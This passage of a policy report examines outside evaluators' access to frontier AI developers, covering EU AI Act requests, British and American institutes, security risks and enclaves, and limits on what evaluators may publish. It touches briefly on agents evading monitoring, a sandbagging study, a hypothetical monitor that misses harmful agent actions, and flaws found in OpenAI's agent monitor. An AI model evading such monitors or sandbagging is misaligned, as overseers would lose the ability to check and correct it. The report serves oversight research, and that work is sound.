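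The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, but lawyers have questioned this. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission may be unable to demand information about models at the stage when, according to Apollo Research, some of the most serious loss-of-control risks arise.

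### The workshop on embedded evaluation

The AI Office is also considering how evaluators should work inside companies. It will hold an online workshop in January 2027 for safety experts and its own staff, with input from developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes an embedded evaluator's access as "employee-like" and cites the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and the white paper by Charnock and colleagues as examples.

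The AI Office asks what evaluators should see, including internal-only models, deployment logs and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long they should stay, how they could widen an assessment once it has begun, and who should resolve disputes. Another question is whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators, which would build on its earlier workshop on their qualifications and independence. Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have so far settled many of these questions in private contracts.

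The workshop could influence what the AI Office expects of developers, though it won't create any new duties. This is because the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. If the AI Office came to count embedded evaluation as state of the art, a developer that refused to host evaluators might have to explain why its own methods were just as good.

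### International panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly gave them no procedure for requesting company data and set no penalty for companies that ignore their requests. In practice, they can use what developers have published, what other researchers have found, and anything a company volunteers.

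For the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and the other contributors also review existing evidence rather than test models or inspect companies. The 2026 edition identifies missing company data as an obstacle to managing risk and attributes the gap to developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary. A review can draw attention to such gaps, and governments may take a complaint more seriously when experts from many countries support it. But if no company has published how often its agents evade monitoring, the reviewers can only report that nobody outside the companies knows.

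Little of what one body learns can reach another, even when they share a member. Bengio is also a member of the EU panel. If he served as rapporteur on an EU request, he could read a developer's confidential reply but could not use it in the international report, because EU panel members may use such material only for the purpose stated in the request.

These panels have a wider membership than the EU's, and their reports can reach governments that have no AI law. Companies also have less reason to treat the panels as opponents. The panels are much better suited to establishing what is already known than to finding out whether a particular company is hiding something.

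### Agreements with British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither began with a legal right to test models, and a company that declines to take part pays no fine. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies supported government testing of advanced models before release, and the UK institute has since negotiated access with individual developers. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

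In return, the institutes offer developers skilled testers and classified government knowledge. Few others can tell a developer whether its model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon.

The access has sometimes gone well beyond what customers get. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the two institutes versions of its systems with and without protections, along with details of how its safeguards worked. OpenAI said the same month that it had given the UK testers helpful-only models and let them read the chain of thought of a model that monitors for safety. This resembles the first of Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access, with some extra information, but it is not white-box access.

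The UK institute also does joint research with companies, such as the sandbagging study with Anthropic and FAR.AI. A regulator investigating Anthropic could hardly have run the same experiment, because it required both sides to cooperate for months on a problem neither had solved.

Public reporting of test results varies. In late 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the institutes warned that they had had limited time. The UK institute's December 2025 report on trends across more than 30 models shows how fast capabilities are growing but does not assess each company. Other results have appeared only in a few lines of a developer's own safety documents, or have not been published. CAISI needed no agreement to publish a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's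 models in 2025, because anyone could download the weights.

### Compulsory and voluntary access compared

Compulsory requests reach companies that would not volunteer. Four developers took part in METR's pilot, while the Commission wrote to more than 30, all of which face the same penalties. Under voluntary arrangements, a cautious company that discloses its problems may look worse than a careless one that discloses nothing.

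Voluntary access was uneven in Europe before August 2026. OpenAI offered the Commission a new model to examine for cybersecurity risks while EU institutions were pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would "ensure" it received access, if needed, once its powers began.

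After the Hugging Face hack, two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to OpenAI with questions. OpenAI replied in September 2026 and explained how its staff respond to alerts, but it did not send the logs, according to The Next Web (2026). Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to produce documents, so OpenAI could continue to withhold the logs. The Commission could fine a company for withholding the same logs if the Act covers the incident.

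Voluntary access has so far gone deeper than compulsory access. The regulation of July 2026 would allow the AI Office to inspect weights and use everything that a developer's employees can, which is more than any of OpenAI's four evaluators can do. But by early December the Commission had not announced any evaluations under Article 92, while METR was already using Anthropic's internal tools and talking freely to its staff. The AI Office also needs enough skilled people to make use of deep access, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

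Voluntary access has also been faster. METR had read OpenAI's transcripts and published its findings on the Hugging Face hack before the Commission sent its formal questions about the incident. The Commission was still assessing the answers in December. Some of this delay is needed for fairness, since a body that can fine a company hundreds of millions of euros has to give it a chance to respond. Voluntary access can also be slow if a company spends months negotiating the terms.

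It is harder to judge which approach produces more candid answers. A developer may have its lawyers answer the Commission, and they have good reason to answer accurately but say no more than each question requires. The fine for misleading answers also gives the company a reason not to lie. An engineer talking with an embedded evaluator may mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. But the engineer can stop talking at any time, and the evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement.

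Documents that companies must hand over still need checking. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. An information request alone can't verify such claims, because the developer writes the reply. The AI Office would have to test the model itself or send in experts to compare the company's account with its records.

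The two kinds of access probably work better together. A company may be more willing to host evaluators if it expects a regulator to ask similar questions later. Evaluators who have worked inside one company can also tell the regulator which records to request from the others, as long as they don't reveal that company's secrets. But for unreleased models, voluntary access may be the only kind available, even in the EU, because of the research exemption.

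## Protecting models and secrets when outsiders have access

Giving outsiders deeper access means trusting more people, accounts and computers with the model. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. A source told Bloomberg that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

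### What could leak

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a study of these risks in May 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The study includes several real cases, though few involve evaluators.

Theft of the weights is the hardest loss to repair, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters and nobody can recall the copies. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing its weights through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the original's answers.

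A rival could use a developer's training methods to build a similar model, even without the weights. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centres. The accused was an insider, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the alleged theft.

Customer data can leak through a trusted supplier. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from a chatbot connected to companies' Salesforce customer records and used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. Thieves could similarly get data through an evaluator with access to a chatbot's usage logs.

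Anyone who takes over an evaluator's account may also gain access to a helpful-only model, which makes evaluators attractive targets. A single break-in at METR during its pilot in early 2026 might have exposed secrets from four competing developers.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and computer security. Google supported the project. The study covers closed models and private evaluators, but not access by regulators.

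With the experts' help, the researchers rated how much each kind of access could contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, "medium" means it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the study gives no rating.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
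|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
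| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix also rates harmful use of the model and access that continues after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk and that no kind of access is entirely safe.

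They call the ratings indicative, and some cells look provisional. For example, elsewhere they name stolen credentials as a risk of connecting a model to other systems, but the matrix has no rating for it. Customers' usage records don't appear either. The ratings also describe what a kind of access makes possible, not how likely a vetted evaluator is to cause harm. Asking a model questions is rated "high" for getting round safeguards, but every paying customer can ask questions too, so the rating is little help in deciding whether to admit an evaluator.

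The study recommends common terms for levels of access, shared standards for granting, monitoring and withdrawing access, and regular sharing of information about incidents. Developers would handle technical protections, such as accounts that expire automatically, and would share most of the procedural and contractual work with evaluators, including a check of the evaluator's security before granting access. Data on incidents would be especially useful because the experts had few public cases to base their ratings on.

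### Two security incidents at METR

METR has since supplied two such cases. METR (2026) described them in August, in *Update on Security at METR*.

In March attackers stole from a METR researcher's personal cloud server a key, which is a kind of password that lets a program query a model. The researcher was running AI agents there through an app written largely by AI, and a fault in the app had silently switched off its login check. Over three weeks the attackers ran up usage worth about $600,000. The theft was hard to notice because the model developer had given METR free credits, so no bill arrived, and because METR's staff were used to very large test runs and spurious error messages. METR also had no way to cap spending on the key. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

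In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get hold of advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished results accessible through its public transcript viewer. METR meant the database to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything non-public.

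METR turned off nearly all its public services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, while it worked out how far the May attack had gone. It has since:

- moved its public services to separate systems
- hired a security lead and paid for more outside testing
- extended its logging and added spending alerts where it could
- clarified its rules on keeping METR credentials on other people's machines
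- begun to review apps before researchers put them online

Before publishing this account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor changes to the wording.

METR's internal barriers worked in March, when the attackers found only the one key. They partly failed in May because files had been stored on the wrong side of them. METR regards both incidents as near misses.

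### Everyday protections and their costs

Many developers would feel safest if outsiders worked on company premises or company laptops, because the files would stay on machines the company controls. But few research teams can spend weeks in someone else's office. Researchers may also be unable to install their own tools, and the company could watch what they do. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) finds that current arrangements are hard to scale because they typically involve long legal agreements, a secure site or tight limits on researchers' questions.

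With staged access, a developer starts by sharing the least sensitive material and adds more as the work requires. If accounts also expire on a fixed date, nobody can later break in through a forgotten one. But each stage takes time to approve, and evaluators may have to reveal what they suspect to justify the next request. Once their accounts expire, they can't check whether a later fix worked.

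Vetting can keep out people with criminal intentions or conflicting loyalties. METR runs background and reference checks, and gives new staff mock interviews to practise keeping secrets, according to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026). Vetting delays projects and may exclude good researchers whose history is hard to verify. It also does little to prevent honest mistakes like the one in March.

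Logs help a developer spot a stolen account and work out what the thief saw, if someone notices the unusual entries. The main drawback for researchers is that a full log reveals their questions to the developer. As a compromise, the developer could record only the time and volume of queries, while the evaluator keeps the text in case of a breach.

Confidentiality agreements can deter leaks and let a company claim damages, but they can't make a leaked secret private again. They also keep well-informed people out of public debate. METR refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even between colleagues who both know which model it is. It warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. It also asks them not to make claims such as that no company is close to a certain capability, except in official statements. Agreements may also allow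 the developer to redact published findings.

### Keeping test questions secret

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as part of the same problem. If a developer learns the test questions, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or because they ended up in a huge collection of training text. That model could score well without being any safer.

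Test material has probably leaked into models often. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models examined. It also cites evidence that the effect on scores grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

An evaluator who queries a model through an ordinary API sends each question to the developer in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and even an honest developer could break it by accident. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect secrecy to matter particularly for tests of hacking ability and tests by governments.

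Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over its weights.

### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Two organisations that don't want to share their secrets can use one as neutral ground:

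1. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave with software they have both agreed on.
2. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer built in. Both sides compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. This check is known as attestation.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions. Each side reviews the other's code. If part of the code is secret, the enclave can restrict that part to a list of approved functions, none of which can send data out.
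4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. In place of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the exercise took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

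In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, with questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, the model answered them inside an enclave on Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

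The two evaluators learned how the model answered but did not see its weights. Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The test showed the public that such an evaluation is possible, but Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the public did not learn how safe the model is.

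The protection was also weaker than the word "cryptographic" might suggest. An enclave is normally secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire. In this trial, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and wasn't supposed to see the questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and some of its proprietary code ran without inspection. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. It probably protects well against accidental leaks, but is less convincing against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which neither side owned, and that seems a better choice when the two sides distrust each other.

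Enclaves add little computing overhead, less than 5% by Trask and colleagues' figures. Agreeing on contracts and reviewing code is a greater burden. Researchers also have to settle the computation in advance, which slows follow-up on surprising results. The trial used a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the timing of messages between processors could leak information.

Hiding questions from the developer also prevents it from seeing whether someone is using a helpful-only model in the enclave to plan an attack. The two sides would need to limit the number of queries or agree on an automatic filter that stops the session without revealing what triggered it.

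An enclave could also allow deeper tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which auditors could record and alter a model's activations without taking the weights out of the enclave. Controls would restrict and monitor what the auditors export.

### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who queries a model remotely can't normally tell whether it is the version that customers will get, but attestation can also help with this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. If a developer did this for both the tested model and the public product, an evaluator could compare the signed fingerprints and detect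 a substitution.

The developer would have to run the public product in enclaves too, which is a considerable demand. Any update would change the fingerprint, so researchers would need to decide whether their old results still applied. The proof covers only what runs inside the enclave, so a filter elsewhere could still alter the answer before a customer sees it.

### When security justifies a refusal

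A company has a strong case for refusing to send its weights to an evaluator's own computers, because a leak would be permanent. This risk doesn't justify refusing white-box tests altogether, since evaluators could run them on company premises or, for smaller models, in a secure enclave.

A developer should also be able to suspend an evaluator's access temporarily if the evaluator has just had a break-in and doesn't yet know what the attackers reached, much as METR suspended its own staff's access in May. Customers' private conversations need protection too, but the developer can often provide totals, or let evaluators read a sample with the names removed on the developer's own machines.

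Security is a much weaker reason to refuse access when evaluators ask for something that many other people already have. A company that sells access to a model can't plausibly claim that letting an evaluator query it with the same safeguards on is too dangerous. The risk of weight theft doesn't justify withholding an incident report either, although the report may contain other secrets that the company could remove.

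Developers should also hold evaluators to a security standard that the developers themselves meet. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies can resist criminal gangs and insiders, but not attackers with state resources. If that is right, these companies can fairly ask evaluators to match their own defences, but not to withstand foreign intelligence services.

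A developer's reason for refusing access also has to apply to the particular group it refuses. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for governments, independent evaluators and computer-security researchers, which public arguments about security tend to mix together. A developer may sensibly withhold a powerful hacking model from thousands of security firms and still let six vetted evaluators test it at the developer's offices. If it refuses the evaluators too, it should be able to explain what could leak and why more limited access wouldn't prevent the leak.

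Keeping evaluators out can leave a company less secure. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

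## What outside researchers may publish

Evaluators who see a company's secrets agree to limits on what they will publish, and how much the public learns depends on the wording of those limits. In November 2026 METR published its conclusions about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, after Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers know about the removal because METR kept the right to mention it.

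### Review, veto, redaction and delay

Suppose an evaluator tests the system a company uses to monitor its AI agents. The system misses 40 of 100 harmful test actions, and the evaluator concludes in a draft that the system is too weak for the company's newest model.

A company with a right of advance review reads the draft before publication. It might point out that someone had switched the monitor off during ten of the tests, and the evaluator could then correct the result to 30 misses in 90, or a third. But an evaluator who hopes for another invitation may also soften a sentence without being told to.

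A veto lets a company stop a report. The four developers in METR's pilot in early 2026 had no veto over the joint report, but each could withdraw without an announcement before approving the use of its information. Withdrawing would have had much the same effect as a veto on the findings about that company.

A company with a right of redaction can remove the miss rate and leave the conclusion in place. How much it can remove depends on the grounds the contract permits. If the contract allows it to remove "any non-public information", the company can remove everything the evaluator learned through special access. If the contract instead lists categories, such as customers' names or details of training methods, each removal must fit one of them.

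The company may also want to delay publication so it can fix the monitor before anyone exploits the weakness. Signatories of the EU's code of practice can normally hold back outside evaluators' findings for at most 30 business days. Without a deadline, a company could keep postponing a report until it had replaced the model.

Two further rights would let the evaluator say that the company removed something from the report, and how much its conclusion depends on what was removed. If the evaluator has neither right, readers of the invented report see only the conclusion that the monitor is too weak, and may suspect that the evaluator had no good evidence. If it can say that something was removed, readers know that evidence exists. If it can also say that its conclusion rests mainly on the missing figure, they know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the figure.

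The main arrangements of 2026 combine these rights in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Its own private facts | Publish the joint report without the companies' approval |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Say that Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depend significantly on them |
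| METR's six employees at Anthropic | Information in certain categories | Publish without a company veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and unconfirmed information from staff | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and report a refusal to confirm something |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about unreleased models | Publish its requests for access and OpenAI's responses |

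Companies can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of their reports. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### How fast research is moving at Anthropic

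METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic shared with METR measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

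Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's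 earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the main gaps. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

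| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | Index scores, including those of unreleased models | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration |
| Is AI the cause? | The estimate of about 80%, comments from staff and an informal staff poll | METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause |
| Could the acceleration continue? | The conclusion that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent it | The analysis of various bottlenecks |

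Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The redacted material may not all be more alarming than what Anthropic left in.

The gaps matter because Anthropic has tied a threshold in its safety policy to this number. Cotra explains that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when overall capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI. In a stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it apparently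 already had.

The published evidence can't settle the matter. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall. The redacted evidence doesn't seem to have settled the matter either, since METR had seen it and still considered 1.3 a reasonable possibility.

METR was able to correct the public record on one point. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than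 two". Anthropic could have removed the private figures, but it apparently let METR publish the comparison.

Outside researchers can also build on public evidence. Cotra, for example, worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power. If each had contributed half, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

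Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives these equal weight, if computing power stays fixed, the work must increase by the square of the desired increase in output. Two to three times the output therefore takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

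In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them about 12 times faster. The polls seem to agree with the result, but METR treated them as very loose evidence, and Cotra's model is deliberately simple. Anyone who doubts the result can change an assumption and redo the calculation, but outsiders can't do that with METR's reasons for the 80% estimate.

### Two sets of terms at Anthropic

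The extent of these redactions seems hard to reconcile with the terms of the embedded arrangement that Anthropic announced three weeks earlier, on 15 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that those terms give the company no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes describes the company's redaction right as covering "certain sensitive findings". Yet METR's November study carries a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

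The two sets of terms governed different work. METR began the study on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement in October, and the study's notice shows that the broad right applied. The same right applied to METR's companion publication of the same date, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The narrower right belongs to the embedded arrangement. The study overlapped with that arrangement for about two weeks and presumably kept the terms it started under.

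Narrower terms might not have changed this study much. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material, and much of what METR examined was information of this kind. If the terms allow Anthropic to redact it, the company could still remove a large part of the evidence on research speed. It would have less reason to redact a study of how quickly staff respond to safety alerts, for example. METR's first report under the October terms should show how Anthropic interprets them.

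### Bad news and staff conversations at OpenAI

According to Apollo Research's summary of its terms with OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR's November notice does not mention this protection. Apollo Research can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

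This rule limits the reasons OpenAI can give for a redaction more than it limits what OpenAI can remove. An unfavourable finding about training will nearly always contain confidential details, so OpenAI could often give an acceptable reason for removing the evidence. Apollo Research's right to explain a redaction's effect is therefore probably the more useful protection. If Apollo wrote that a redaction had removed the only evidence against one of the four claims it is testing, readers could judge for themselves why OpenAI wanted the redaction.

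The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. For example, if an engineer says that staff ignored a warning about a training run, Apollo Research can rely on company records that show the warning and the lack of any reply. If the warning was only spoken, Apollo Research needs OpenAI's confirmation.

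Some rule like this is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of the story, and a formal statement gives readers something they can hold OpenAI responsible for. But some of the most useful things employees know, such as whether a manager discouraged people from raising concerns, leave no record, so OpenAI would have to confirm a criticism of itself in writing.

METR's study of Anthropic illustrates what such a rule could keep researchers from publishing. METR published one researcher's remark that colleagues test many more ideas now that AI has shortened the work on each, which used to take a day or two. It also published another researcher's view that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, which is valuable because it counts against METR's own conclusion. At OpenAI, Apollo Research would need the company's confirmation or independent support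 to publish remarks like these.

### Whether evidence about risk should be public

Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and most company safety claims are too imprecise to verify. An evaluator who simply called a claim true or false would be judging it without agreed standards. Cotra thinks investigators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence from which people can eventually develop such standards.

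Cotra sees three benefits in making that evidence public:

- Companies could learn in detail how their competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, and test whether the same methods work for them. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for them to share such details privately.
- Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.
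- Other experts could judge the evaluators. If evaluators had to show their methods and evidence, a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to make redactions to protect intellectual property, and that they lack time to document everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack included an appendix on its methods, but not METR's code or the prompts it gave to the AI agents that read the transcripts. Readers also have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but Cotra wants to spare them from also having to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

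In September 2026, soon after the companies' pledges, the American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The article draws a related distinction between access and evidence, and frames the problem as how to make the results of outside access useful. In METR's study, for example, METR had exceptional access, but readers can examine only the evidence that Anthropic left in. A company could truthfully advertise how much it showed an evaluator even if the public could not check any important conclusion.

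Developers reply that full publication would help their competitors. Anthropic told METR that it intended its redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa.

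This is a serious argument, especially for a study of research speed, because someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly should hesitate to publish the methods that sped it up. However, the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

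The argument is weaker for other kinds of evidence. Cotra wants companies to copy one another's safety methods, so publication is beneficial if it teaches a competitor to monitor agents better. Attackers could exploit a precise description of a flaw in that monitoring, but usually only until the company fixes it, so a delay is easier to justify than a permanent redaction. Knowing what share of harmful actions a monitor misses would help attackers much less than knowing how to get past it. Instructions for making a model help with a biological weapon are different, because they might work on other models for years.

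Commercial secrets also lose value with time, so a contract could set a date, perhaps a year after publication, on which redactions made for commercial reasons lapse unless the company justifies them again. The disclosure would come too late to affect a decision about the current model, but it would let scientists check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well.

To inform current decisions, someone other than the evaluator and the company could read the full version. For example, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see all of METR's study and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature or regulator could act on evidence that it couldn't publish. This kind of access would do little for Cotra's aims, though, because outside scientists still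 couldn't test the reasoning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had uncovered a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

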